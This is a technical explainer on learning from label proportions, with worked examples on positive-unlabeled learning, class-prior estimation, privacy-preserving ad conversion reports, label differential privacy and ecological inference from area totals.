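No weighting of ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ on the folder with 75% spam alone can correctly estimate every filter's error rate. Any such weighting gives one fixed penalty to each email that the filter flags and another to each email that it lets through. A filter that flags everything has an error rate of 70% in the population, so the penalty for flagging must be 0.7. A filter that flags nothing has an error rate of 30%, so the penalty for letting an email through must be 0.3. But a perfect filter flags 75% of this folder, so its estimated error rate would be 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% instead of 0.

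Lu and colleagues prove that no value of θ solves this problem if the features separate the classes. A learner therefore also cannot use a single set to check a classifier produced by another method, such as clustering.

### The cost of similar proportions

The weights grow as θ approaches θ′. With shares of 52% and 48%, each email in the first folder contributes 3.9ℓ₊ − 8.4ℓ₋, and each in the second contributes 9.1ℓ₋ − 3.6ℓ₊. For two sets of equal size and losses with ℓ₊ + ℓ₋ = 1, Lu and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to a factor that equals 2 for the first pair of folders and 25 for the second. The second pair needs about 156 times as many instances to reach the same bound, a ratio similar to the one for the mean map.

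Lu and colleagues trained deep networks on four image datasets. With shares of 90% and 10%, the networks were in most cases about as accurate as networks trained on every label. With 80% and 20%, they were slightly worse, but still better than networks trained on a tenth of the labels. Misstating the shares by up to 20% barely changed the error rate, which stayed between 11.9% and 12.2% on CIFAR-10 with shares of 70% and 30%. This is probably because the network separates these classes well, so few images lie near the decision threshold.

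The method also had a lower error rate than proportion-SVM in all nine tests on small datasets where both could run. On a spam dataset, its error rate was 12.5%, compared with 29.2% for proportion-SVM. Two large bags are a poor setting for proportion-SVM, though, because two totals barely constrain its search for labels.

### Pairing many bags

With more than two bags, a learner can pair them and add up the two-set losses, as Scott and Zhang do for the balanced error. In each pair, the bag with the higher proportion of positives serves as a sample of positives contaminated with negatives, and the other as a sample of negatives contaminated with positives. Scott and Zhang call such samples mutually contaminated.

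*Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise* extends the idea to several classes and corrects the network's predictions instead of the loss:

1. Divide the bags at random into groups, each with as many bags as there are classes.
2. Give every instance the number of its bag as a noisy label.
3. Use the proportions to compute a matrix T, which holds the probability that an instance of each class lands in each bag of the group.
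4. Multiply the network's class probabilities by T to get a probability for each bag number, and train with the log loss on the actual bag numbers.

If the folders with 75% and 25% spam are the same size, a spam email comes from the 75% folder with probability 0.75 and a legitimate one with probability 0.25. When the network gives an email a spam probability of 0.9, the predicted probability that it comes from the 75% folder is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The loss is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36 if the email is in that folder and −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if it is not. This loss cannot fall below zero, unlike a loss with negative weights.

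The error bound is still looser when bags have similar proportions. The paper bounds the excess error rate by the square root of the excess training loss, times a factor that measures how hard T is to invert. For equal-sized folders, this factor is proportional to 2 with shares of 75% and 25%, and to 25 with shares of 52% and 48%, as in the two-set bound. The theory also requires the population's class shares to be a weighted average of the shares in each group of bags, with all weights positive. With p = 0.3, a pair with 75% and 25% meets this condition, but a pair with 75% and 40% does not. The practical versions of the algorithm avoid this requirement by using a separate class prior for each group.

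Because each instance has its own noisy label, training does not have to load whole bags. In the paper's experiments, methods that loaded whole bags sometimes ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte processor when bags had 512 or more instances.

Both approaches to pairing need bags whose proportions differ. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that random bags all have the same underlying proportion, so the two-set method would fail on them. A learner could still sort random bags by their reported proportions, as before, and pool the upper and lower halves. With p = 0.3, the proportions of the two halves would differ by about 9 percentage points for bags of 64 and by under 5 points for bags of 256. This gap shrinks like 1/√k, so the number of instances needed would grow roughly in proportion to k. The label-noise method pairs bags at random, which may be why it trailed plain matching by 18 points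 on the random CIFAR-10 bags of 16 described earlier. But it usually won in its own paper's tests, where the proportions varied widely.

### Positive-unlabeled learning

If one set contains only positives (θ = 1) and the other is a sample of the population (θ′ = p), the two-set risk simplifies to

R = p E_P[ℓ₊] − p E_P[ℓ₋] + E_U[ℓ₋].

This setting is called *positive-unlabeled learning*. It suits data with some confirmed positives and no confirmed negatives. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of medical records that note some diagnoses, where an unmarked record does not mean that the patient is healthy.

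The last term treats every unlabeled instance as negative. The middle term subtracts the loss this wrongly adds for the positives among them, and the first term adds their correct loss.

Unlabeled data can be more useful than a modest number of labeled negatives. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) cites a comparison of error bounds that favors positive-unlabeled learning when p/√n₊ + 1/√n_U < (1 − p)/√n₋, where n₊, n₋ and n_U are the numbers of labeled positives, labeled negatives and unlabeled instances. With p = 0.4, 1,000 positives and 50,000 unlabeled instances, this holds for fewer than about 1,200 labeled negatives. The comparison assumes that the model is not too flexible.

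### When the estimated risk falls below zero

The last two terms of the risk together estimate (1 − p)E_N[ℓ₋], which cannot be negative. On a finite training set, however, a flexible network can make their sum negative by memorizing which instances have labels. Suppose p = 0.5 and the loss lies between 0 and 1. If the network gives the labeled positives a probability of 1 of being positive and everything else a probability of 0, the three terms are 0, −0.5 and 0. The estimated risk is then −0.5, even though the network misclassifies every unlabeled positive. With the log loss, the estimate has no lower limit. EasyLLP has the same weakness.

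Kiryo and colleagues observed this with a small network that had to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The training risk became negative, while the test risk stopped improving and ended higher than that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives. Their *non-negative correction* replaces the estimate for the negatives with zero whenever it falls below zero:

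R̃ = p E_P[ℓ₊] + max{0, E_U[ℓ₋] − p E_P[ℓ₋]}.

During training, the algorithm computes the difference inside the braces for each small batch. If the difference is negative, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which partly undoes the memorization. The corrected estimate is too high on average, but for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample size grows.

In tests with 1,000 labeled positives, the correction stopped the overfitting on all four datasets. It also beat ordinary training with 1,000 positives and roughly 250 to 560 negatives on three of them and matched it on the fourth. Because Kiryo and colleagues chose the number of negatives partly so that positive-unlabeled learning could do better, the comparison shows only that it can be better.

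Until the difference reaches zero, the corrected loss still rewards classifying unlabeled positives as negative. Garg and colleagues instead rank the unlabeled instances before each pass through the data, drop the fraction p that look most positive, and train on the rest as negatives. On CIFAR-10, split into two groups of five classes, this reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the non-negative correction. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) keeps the non-negative form but changes the loss to handle rare positives that are hard to tell from negatives.

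### How a wrong class prior moves the threshold

All these methods need p, and a learner often has to guess it. Let p̂ be the value it uses. For instances with features x, the estimated cost of predicting positive is U(x) − p̂P(x), where U(x) and P(x) are the densities of x among unlabeled instances and positives. The estimated cost of predicting negative is p̂P(x). The best classifier therefore predicts positive when 2p̂P(x) > U(x). Since η(x) = pP(x)/U(x), this is the same as

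η(x) > p/(2p̂).

With the correct prior, the threshold is one half. If p̂ is half of p or less, the classifier never predicts positive.

Suppose that 30% of email is spam and that a filter gives each email a single score. The scores are normally distributed with mean 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email, and standard deviation 1 in both classes.

| Prior the learner uses | Flags an email if its true spam probability exceeds | Spam missed | Legitimate email flagged | Error rate |
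|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 (never) | 100% | 0% | 30.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 49% | 2% | 16.4% |
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.50 | 28% | 8% | 13.9% |
| 0.44 | 0.34 | 18% | 14% | 15.1% |

The wrong prior changes the threshold but not the order in which the ideal filter ranks emails, so the AUC stays the same.

Kiryo and colleagues tested the non-negative method with priors from 0.8 to 1.2 times the true prior. Priors that were too low hurt performance more than priors that were too high, as in the table. On CIFAR-10, a prior that was 20% too high gave the best result. They attribute this to overfitting, since a larger prior triggers the correction more often.

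### Why the data do not determine the prior

The unlabeled set is a mixture, U = pP + (1 − p)N, and the learner has samples only from U and P. If 30 of 100 unlabeled emails are spam, the same data are also consistent with only 20 being spam and the other 80 belonging to a legitimate class that includes 10 emails that look exactly like spam. The learner cannot rule this out because it never sees a confirmed legitimate email. The data therefore give only an upper limit for p.

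The ambiguity disappears if some region of the feature space contains only positives. If a phrase never appears in legitimate email, for example, every unlabeled email with the phrase is spam. The fraction of unlabeled emails that contain the phrase is then p times the fraction of known spam that contains it, so dividing the first fraction by the second gives p. *Irreducibility* is the weaker condition that N is not a mixture that includes P.

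If the region also contains negatives, the estimate is too high by (1 − p)N(A)/P(A), where P(A) and N(A) are the shares of positives and negatives in the region. For example, "your invoice" appears in 40% of spam and 8% of legitimate email. With p = 0.3, it appears in 17.6% of unlabeled email, so the estimate is 0.176/0.4 = 0.44, the wrong prior in the last row of the table. A rarer phrase that appears in 10% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate email would give a closer but noisier estimate, 0.307, because fewer emails contain the phrase.

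### Estimating the prior from classifier scores

Charles Elkan and Keith Noto proposed an estimator in 2008 that starts from a classifier trained to separate labeled from unlabeled instances. It relies on the *selected-at-random* assumption, under which every positive has the same probability c of receiving a label, whatever its features. This would fail if doctors mostly recorded severe cases. Under the assumption, the probability that an instance has a label is

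s(x) = cη(x).

Once the learner knows c, it can divide s(x) by c to get η(x), and divide the overall share of labeled instances by c to get p. Elkan and Noto estimate c as the average of s(x) over held-out labeled positives. This estimate is correct only if η(x) = 1 for every positive, which means the classes do not overlap. If p = 0.3, c = 0.2 and η averages 0.8 among positives, the estimate of c is 0.16. The labeled share is 0.06, so the estimate of p is 0.06/0.16 = 0.375.

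Later work needs less separation. Lin (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, also reduces each instance to a classifier score, then applies a statistical method for estimating how many of a large set of hypotheses are true. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes an approach by Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues that reduces overestimation by excluding any prior that would make pP(x) larger than U(x).

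Garg and colleagues look for a nearly pure region at the top of the score range. Their *best bin estimator* works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to separate positives from unlabeled instances, and score held-out data from both sets.
2. For each threshold, compute the share of unlabeled instances above it and the share of positives above it, and divide the first by the second.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, which is larger when few positives lie above the threshold.
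4. Choose the threshold where the ratio plus the margin is smallest, and return the ratio.

If some threshold has only positives above it, the estimate converges to p at a rate of 1/√n. The full version alternates between this estimator and the training procedure that drops likely positives. The table gives the absolute error of the estimated prior, in percentage points, when the true prior was 50%.

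| Data | Alternating method | Best bin only | Elkan and Noto | Kernel method (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two groups of five classes | 2.6 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Photographs of dogs and cats | 7.8 | 17.6 | 22.6 | 33.1 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Movie reviews | 0.8 | 1.1 | 12.0 | not run |

Garg and colleagues used true labels to choose when to stop training the classifiers behind the best-bin and Elkan–Noto columns, so these errors would probably be larger in practice. Even the best method can miss by 8 points when the classes are hard to separate, as it did on the dogs and cats.

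The prior may also differ between the population that supplied the labeled positives and the one where the classifier will operate. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) estimates the new prior directly by matching distributions and gives a computable error bound.

### Using independence instead of a pure region

Irreducibility is hard to verify because nobody observes the negatives on their own. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features are independent within a class. Under this assumption, both θ and θ′ can be determined from two unlabeled sets.

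Suppose two features are independent within each class, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their averages in the two classes. In a mixture with a share t of positives, the covariance of the features is t(1 − t)Δ₁Δ₂. If both differences are nonzero, the covariance is zero only when the mixture is pure, at t = 0 or t = 1. The learner can therefore form weighted combinations wU + (1 − w)U′, where w may be negative or above 1, and search for the two values of w that make the covariance zero. For sets with 75% and 25% positives, these values are 1.5 and −0.5. The distance between them equals 1/(θ − θ′) = 2, and solving for the shares gives 0.75 and 0.25.

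Hirose and colleagues also provide statistical tests of the independence assumption that use only the unlabeled sets. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, extend the approach to several classes, where each class needs at least one pair of independent features. They check a candidate for a pure class by measuring on held-out data whether its two features are independent. The independence assumption can easily fail, for example because spam with many links also tends to contain certain words, but these checks give some chance of detecting the failure.

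### What recent benchmarks found

*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods on two image datasets and two smaller ones. No method was best in every case, and some early methods did well.

They also found a common mistake in earlier comparisons. The risk formula assumes that the unlabeled set is a sample of the whole population. Many experiments instead label some of the positives in a single sample and move them to a separate set. The remaining unlabeled set then has a positive share of (1 − c)p/(1 − cp), where c is again the share of positives with labels. With p = 0.3 and c = 0.5, this is 17.6%. Putting the labeled positives back into the unlabeled set when computing E_U[ℓ₋] corrects the mistake.

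The table gives test accuracy before and after the repair; guessing gives 50%. The two CIFAR-10 tasks differ in which classes count as positive. Dist-PU is a 2022 method that matches the average prediction to the class prior.

| Method | CIFAR-10, task 1 | CIFAR-10, task 2 | ImageNette, task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk | 80.2 → 85.9 | 66.2 → 77.2 | 71.1 → 75.0 |
| Non-negative correction | 82.0 → 85.5 | 74.3 → 77.7 | 75.6 → 76.5 |
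| Dist-PU | 81.6 → 87.1 | 73.5 → 72.6 | 70.4 → 72.0 |
| Dropping likely positives (Garg and colleagues) | 85.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 |

After the repair, the unbiased risk, the oldest of these methods, was within about four points of the best score in each column.

Many earlier papers also used labeled negatives to choose settings, even though the method is meant for data without them. Wang and colleagues chose settings with two scores that need only positives and unlabeled data. The first, a proxy for accuracy, is 2p times the share of held-out positives that the classifier flags, plus the share of unlabeled instances that it does not flag. This equals the accuracy plus p. The filter with the correct prior in the earlier table flags 71.8% of spam and leaves 73.1% of all email unflagged, so its score is 0.431 + 0.731 = 1.162, and subtracting 0.3 gives its accuracy of 86.2%, up to rounding. The second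 score is the AUC with all unlabeled instances counted as negatives. It ranks classifiers in the same order as the true AUC and does not require p.

The score used to select a method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. On the first CIFAR-10 task, the 2023 method Holistic-PU reached 81.8% when Wang and colleagues selected its settings with true labels, but only 50.2% when they used the proxy for accuracy.

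## Aggregated conversion reports in online advertising

Advertisers bid for ad space in automated auctions, and the right bid depends on how likely a click is to lead to a *conversion*, which is a purchase, a sign-up or another result the advertiser wants. Predicting conversions would be ordinary classification if the ad company knew which clicks converted. But the click might happen on a news site and the purchase on the shop's site, so matching them requires tracking the person across sites.

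Ad companies have long linked ad clicks to conversions using third-party cookies, which let a company recognize the same browser on many websites. Applebaum and colleagues note that Safari and Firefox have replaced these cookies with systems that report only totals. The ad company then knows the features of each click but only the total number of conversions that followed. Each click is an instance, its label is whether it converted, and the clicks that share a total form a bag.

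### What advertisers receive in late 2026

Apple's system for iPhone and iPad apps started as SKAdNetwork, and its successor, AdAttributionKit, works alongside it. Apple's *Meet AdAttributionKit* and Apple's *Measuring ad performance with AdAttributionKit* describe the process:

1. An ad network signs an ad that carries a four-digit *source identifier*, which the network chooses to represent the campaign. Another app displays the ad.
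2. A person taps the ad and installs the advertised app within 30 days.
3. As the person uses the app, it records a conversion value on the device. The fine value is a number from 0 to 63 whose meaning the developer chooses, and the coarse value is low, medium or high.
4. Apple checks how many installations the ad has produced and decides how much detail to release.
5. A day or two after the person first opens the app, the device sends the network a signed message about this installation, called a *postback*. It contains nothing that identifies the person or the device. Up to two more can follow.

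When the crowd is small, the postback contains only two digits of the source identifier and omits the app that showed the ad. It includes the coarse conversion value instead of the fine one, or neither. Apple has never disclosed how large the crowd must be, according to AdExchanger's *Meet SKAdNetwork 4.0*.

Chrome's Attribution Reporting API did return noisy totals. In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire the API, citing low adoption of this and related tools (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). Google had already decided to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, so advertisers there can still link individual clicks to purchases. The service that computed the totals was due to stop by late December 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*). The rest of the API has lasted longer because a few widely used advertising scripts still call it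 on about 20% of page loads. The September 2026 release notes still described its removal as planned (Google, 2026, *Chrome 153*).

Firefox 128 included an experimental feature for measuring ads, but Mozilla never activated it and later removed it, according to Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*.

Google and Mozilla are now working on a common standard at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026) is a September working draft that may still change, with editors from Google, Mozilla and Meta. In the draft, the ad company assigns each ad impression or click to a numbered bucket, and the browser stores the number. When the person buys something, the shop requests a report, and the browser returns an encrypted one that adds 1 to the right bucket. If the person never saw the ad, the report looks the same but contains only zeros. The shop sends a batch of at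 least 20 reports to an aggregation service, which returns the total for each bucket with random noise added.

Apple's system is therefore the only one of these now used at scale to limit what advertisers receive. The research on LLP for web advertising is mostly preparation for a system like the one in the W3C draft.

### One campaign

Suppose a shop's campaign receives 20,000 clicks, and 400 of them lead to a purchase. Under the W3C draft, the ad company knows which clicks it put in each bucket and gets back a noisy count of the purchases in that bucket, so each bucket is a bag in the sense used in learning from label proportions.

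The noise has a scale of 2/ε when each purchase counts as 1. The privacy parameter ε is 1 by default, and a smaller ε means more noise. If the aggregation service uses Laplace noise, as expected in the draft, the standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8 purchases per bucket at the default ε. The table compares this with the chance variation in the number of purchases.

| Buckets | Clicks in each | Expected purchases | Chance variation | Noise |
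|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 400 | 19.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 100 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The noise is smaller than chance variation with 20 buckets but twice as large with 200, where many buckets will have negative purchase totals. Negative totals also break proportion matching with the log loss, because the loss then has no lower limit. Replacing them with zero avoids this but makes the average purchase rate too high.

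Some errors don't average out. The draft gives each browser a weekly privacy budget for each shop, and once the budget runs out, the browser's reports contain only zeros. The system also misses purchases by people who click on a phone and buy on a laptop. A model trained on these totals therefore learns the probability of a *reported* purchase, which is lower than the probability of a purchase.

Now suppose the campaign advertises the shop's app on iPhones, and the 20,000 taps lead to 400 installations and 100 purchases. The ad network gives each of 40 combinations of picture and audience its own source identifier, hoping to get 40 bags of 500 taps with about ten installations each. If Apple considers these crowds too small and releases only the two digits of each identifier that stand for the campaign, all 40 bags merge into one. Applebaum and colleagues also expect that totals may cover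 whole campaigns.

Missing conversion values also make the number of purchases uncertain. If 150 of the 400 postbacks arrive without a value and the other 250 show 70 purchases, the true number could be anywhere from 70 to 220. The network gets 70 if it counts missing values as no purchase, and 112 if it assumes that they follow the same pattern as the rest. But values go missing in small crowds, which may behave differently. Coarse values lose information too, since a developer who uses "high" for any purchase can't distinguish a $5 order from a $500 one.

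### The Criteo challenge

In 2021 the advertising company Criteo ran a public competition to measure how much accuracy is lost by learning from noisy totals. *Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge* (Diemert, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which came from about 92 million ad displays with 19 features each. Competitors had to predict whether each display led to a click (about 10% did) and whether it led to a sale (about 0.5% did).

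The organizers aggregated 88 million of the displays into 190 tables, one for each feature and one for each pair of features. Each row gave the number of displays, clicks and sales for one value or pair of values, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 17 added to each count. This is harder than ordinary LLP because the features of these displays, like the labels, are available only as totals. Participants also received two small sets of individual displays, a labeled set one thousandth the size of the hidden data and an unlabeled test set of about a million displays.

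The winning team trained a logistic regression with a weight for every feature value and pair of values. As with Chen and colleagues' additive models, the gradient for a weight is the number of clicks in its table row minus the number the model predicts for that row. The tables contain the click counts, but the prediction requires individual displays, so the team ran the model on the unlabeled test displays and scaled the result up.

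For example, suppose the row for phones on sports sites reports 1,000 displays and 120 clicks. If the model gives such displays an average click probability of 10% in the unlabeled set, it predicts 100 clicks. The gradient is 20, so training raises the weight. For a row this small, the noise alone could explain the difference, but rows with many displays are much more reliable.

Most other teams instead trained on the small labeled set and added the click rates from the tables as extra features.

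| Training data | Log loss, clicks | Log loss, sales |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 million individual displays | 0.2232 | 0.01718 |
| Winning team | 0.2287 (2.5% worse) | 0.01758 (2.4% worse) |
| Noisy tables only | 0.238 (7% worse) | 0.0186 (8% worse) |
| None (always predict the average rate) | 0.3245 (45% worse) | 0.02595 (51% worse) |

The 2.5% loss is larger than it sounds. Diemert and colleagues found that even with 3.5 million unlabeled displays, the winning method was only about as good as ordinary training on a tenth of the individual data. Removing the noise barely helped this method, so most of the loss came from aggregation. Noise became a serious problem only at much higher levels, where the method that starts from the labeled sample did better.

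The winning result is somewhat optimistic because the team trained on the features of the test displays. Training on other displays gave a result that was only slightly worse if the penalty on large weights was strong enough.

The third row of the table comes from an earlier method that needs no individual displays. It fits a model of how features occur together, generates artificial displays from that model and uses them in place of real ones. *Learning from aggregated data with a maximum entropy model* (2022) continues this line of work with a maximum-entropy model, which assumes as little as possible beyond the totals it has to match.

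### How totals reveal individual labels

Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that aggregating labels is not differentially private, so it does not formally limit what an attacker can learn about one person. Large bags do not guarantee privacy either.

The simplest way to expose someone is to compare totals for overlapping groups. If a shop learns that 7 of 100 clicks led to purchases, and that 6 of 99 of those clicks did, it knows that the person behind the remaining click bought something. A minimum bag size does not prevent this, because both groups are large. The minimum of 20 reports in the W3C draft would also not protect anyone by itself, since a shop could combine one real report with 19 from its own browsers.

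An accurate model has a similar effect with a single total. In a bag of 20 clicks, a model might give 19 people a 0.1% chance of buying and one person a 50% chance. If the total is 0, that person did not buy. If it is 1, there is a 98% probability that this person was the buyer. The better the model predicts the other members of a bag, the more the total reveals about the person whose prediction is uncertain.

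*Differential privacy* limits such inferences by adding noise. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. With the noise in the W3C draft, adding or removing one purchase in a bucket changes the probability of any reported total by a factor of at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. An attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a person made a purchase can therefore raise that estimate to at most about 62%, even if the attacker knows every other label in the bag.

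The factors multiply when a person's data contribute to several totals. After three such reports, the limit is 82%. For this reason, the draft requires browsers to keep a privacy budget, and the aggregation service must reject any report it has already processed.

Every display in the Criteo data contributed to 190 tables, so noise with a standard deviation of 17 gave only a weak guarantee of ε = 10, which allows one display to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000. Diemert and colleagues note that the same noise would have given ε = 5 if the tables had separately counted displays without clicks, clicks without sales, and sales, because each display would then have affected one number per table instead of up to three.

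The organizers also dropped rows with fewer than ten displays before adding the noise. A tenth display therefore makes a missing row appear, however much noise is added. Randomly combining rows into a fixed number of groups avoids this and hardly affected accuracy in their test.

### Differential privacy for labels at equal accuracy

*Label differential privacy* applies the same limit only to a person's label and treats the features as public. The simplest mechanism flips each yes-or-no label with probability q = 1/(1 + e^ε) and publishes the result. Nobody can tell whether a particular label was flipped, but the learner knows q and can correct for the flips on average.

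This allows a direct comparison with random bags. If the features explain only a small part of the variation in the labels, a random bag of any size is about as informative as one individual label. For each bag size, the table gives the share of labels that the mechanism can flip while keeping the data as informative as random bags, and the resulting ε.

| Bag size | 50% of clicks convert | 2% of clicks convert |
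|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.5% flipped, ε = 0.51 | 16% flipped, ε = 1.65 |
| 64 | 44% flipped, ε = 0.25 | 29% flipped, ε = 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 48% flipped, ε = 0.06 | 44% flipped, ε = 0.23 |

Against an attacker with no other information, the two methods protect people about equally well. With bags of 64 and half of all clicks converting, the attacker guesses a label correctly 55% of the time on average from the total and 56% of the time from a flipped label. But if the attacker knows the other 63 labels, the total reveals the last one, while the success rate for the flipped label stays at 56%. This fits the 2024 study of label inference attacks mentioned earlier, whose results also favored random flipping.

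Randomly flipping labels is a poor way to count purchases. W3C prefers to add noise once, to the total, because noise in individual reports accumulates. With ε = 1, the estimate of the 400 purchases has a standard error of about 136 if the labels of the 20,000 clicks are flipped, and 1.4 if noise is added to the total.

Whether noisy totals or flipped labels are better for training a model depends on how the ad company forms its bags. If it splits the 20,000 clicks into 20 random bags and adds noise to each total at ε = 1, the totals are about as informative as 18 individual labels, while the flipped labels are about as informative as 417. But if the company wants to compare purchase rates after clicks on two pictures, each with half of the clicks, it can use one bag for each picture. The standard error of the difference is then 0.2 percentage points, the same as with every true label. With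 flipped labels, it is 1.4 points, which is too imprecise for a purchase rate of 2%.

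## Ecological inference: individual behavior from area totals

*Ecological inference* uses area totals to estimate how groups of individuals behave. Census offices and election officials published such totals long before ad companies did. Each area corresponds to a bag in learning from label proportions. The researcher usually wants an average for each group, such as the share of Black voters who chose a candidate, rather than a prediction for each person.

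### Robinson's correlations

In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* how badly inferring individual behavior from area totals can go wrong. Robinson used 1930 US census data on people aged ten and over to compute the same correlations across individuals and across areas.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
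|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so the state correlation with race has the right sign, but it is almost four times as strong as the individual correlation. The state correlation with foreign birth has the wrong sign. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the US, yet states with a larger share of immigrants had lower illiteracy rates. Immigrants had mostly settled in states where the native-born population was well educated.

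The correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate can be positive among individuals but negative across states. In two hypothetical states, 10% of immigrants are illiterate. In the first state, immigrants make up 30% of the population and 1% of natives are illiterate. In the second, immigrants make up 2% of the population and 6% of natives are illiterate. Immigrants are more likely than natives to be illiterate in both states, but the state with more immigrants has the lower overall illiteracy rate, 3.7% compared with 6.1%.

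Robinson also gave a formula that links the two kinds of correlation. Let c_X² and c_Y² be the shares of each trait's variance that lie between areas, r_E the correlation across areas and r_W the average correlation among individuals within an area. The individual correlation is then

r = c_X c_Y r_E + √((1 − c_X²)(1 − c_Y²)) r_W.

If 9% of the variance of each trait lies between areas, the area correlation r_E has a weight of only 0.09 in the individual correlation. An r_E of −0.619 then contributes −0.06 and a within-area correlation r_W of 0.19 contributes +0.17, so the individual correlation is about 0.12. Area totals determine r_E but not r_W.

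The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between the individuals in them. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike described it in 1939, and the name dates from 1958. Robinson concluded that area correlations cannot substitute for individual ones, and hoped this would stop researchers from computing "meaningless correlations". Later researchers instead studied what else they could learn from the totals.

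### Bounds

Suppose a voting precinct has 100 voters, 60 in group A and 40 in group B, and 70 of them vote yes. If everyone in A votes yes, the other 10 yes votes come from B, so 25% of B votes yes. If everyone in B votes yes, the other 30 come from A, so 50% of A votes yes. Support is therefore between 50% and 100% in A and between 25% and 100% in B.

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis introduced these bounds in 1953. If s is A's share of the precinct and α the share of yes votes, A's support lies between

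max(0, (α − (1 − s))/s) and min(1, α/s).

The bounds require no assumptions, and they are tight when a precinct is nearly homogeneous or nearly unanimous. In a precinct that is 95% A and votes 70% yes, support among A is between 68% and 74%. But many precincts are mixed, and their bounds can be wide. Based only on the national totals in Robinson's data, illiteracy among immigrants could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, note that the intervals for different groups almost always overlap in practice, so the bounds rarely show which group is more supportive.

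### Goodman's regression

Goodman's regression, which recovered the label probabilities of types a and b earlier, gives a single estimate for each group. The sociologist and statistician Leo Goodman proposed it, also in 1953. It assumes that the two groups' rates of support, r_A and r_B, are the same in every precinct, or at least do not vary systematically with the precinct's composition or size. This *constancy assumption* holds under a stable label rule with group membership as the only feature. The expected share of yes votes is then a straight line in s, equal to r_B at s = 0 and r_A at s = 1.

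Suppose a second precinct is 20% A and votes 42% yes. The first precinct's A share is 40 points higher and its yes vote is 28 points higher, so the line through the two has a slope of 0.7. Extending the line to 0% A and 100% A gives estimated support of 28% in B and 98% in A. If the second precinct had voted 38% yes, the estimates would have been 22% in B and an impossible 102% in A.

Such impossible estimates occur in practice. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) fitted the line to precincts in a Wisconsin congressional district and estimated that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had supported the Republican candidate for the House. An impossible estimate doesn't prove that the assumption is false, because sampling variation can also push the line past 100% when it extends far beyond the observed precincts. This risk is greatest for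 small minorities and for groups whose share barely varies. For example, estimates of the gender gap are unstable because nearly every precinct is about half women.

The constancy assumption can also fail without producing an impossible estimate. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties where a larger share of residents were Black. A line fitted to those counties suggests that Black voters preferred Wallace, but in a survey of the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black voters said they had voted for him. Wallace's support came from white voters and was strongest where they had many Black neighbors. Goodman had warned against taking constancy for granted.

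### King's model

The political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with the regression in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997). The model treats each precinct's pair of rates (r_A, r_B) as a draw from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that both rates stay between 0% and 100%. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the center, spread and correlation of the distribution that make the observed totals most probable.
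2. For each precinct, keep only the pairs of rates that reproduce its total exactly. These pairs lie on a line segment, and its ends are the Duncan–Davis bounds.
3. Estimate the precinct's rates by averaging over the part of the distribution on that segment. Combine the precincts, weighted by the size of each group, to get overall rates.

If the distribution is centered on 80% for A and 30% for B, it predicts 60% yes votes in the first precinct, 10 points below the actual 70%. If the two rates vary equally and independently, the model raises A's rate to about 92% and B's to 38%. If the variance of B's rate is four times as large, it raises A's to 86% and B's to 46%. (Both calculations ignore the cutoffs.) Every estimate falls within the bounds, but where it falls depends on the assumed distribution.

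David Freedman and three colleagues reviewed King's book in 1998 and tested the method on data where they knew the individual answers. They concluded that the method could fail and that its diagnostics did not reliably detect the failures. King replied in 1999 that they had misunderstood both his approach and their own analyses.

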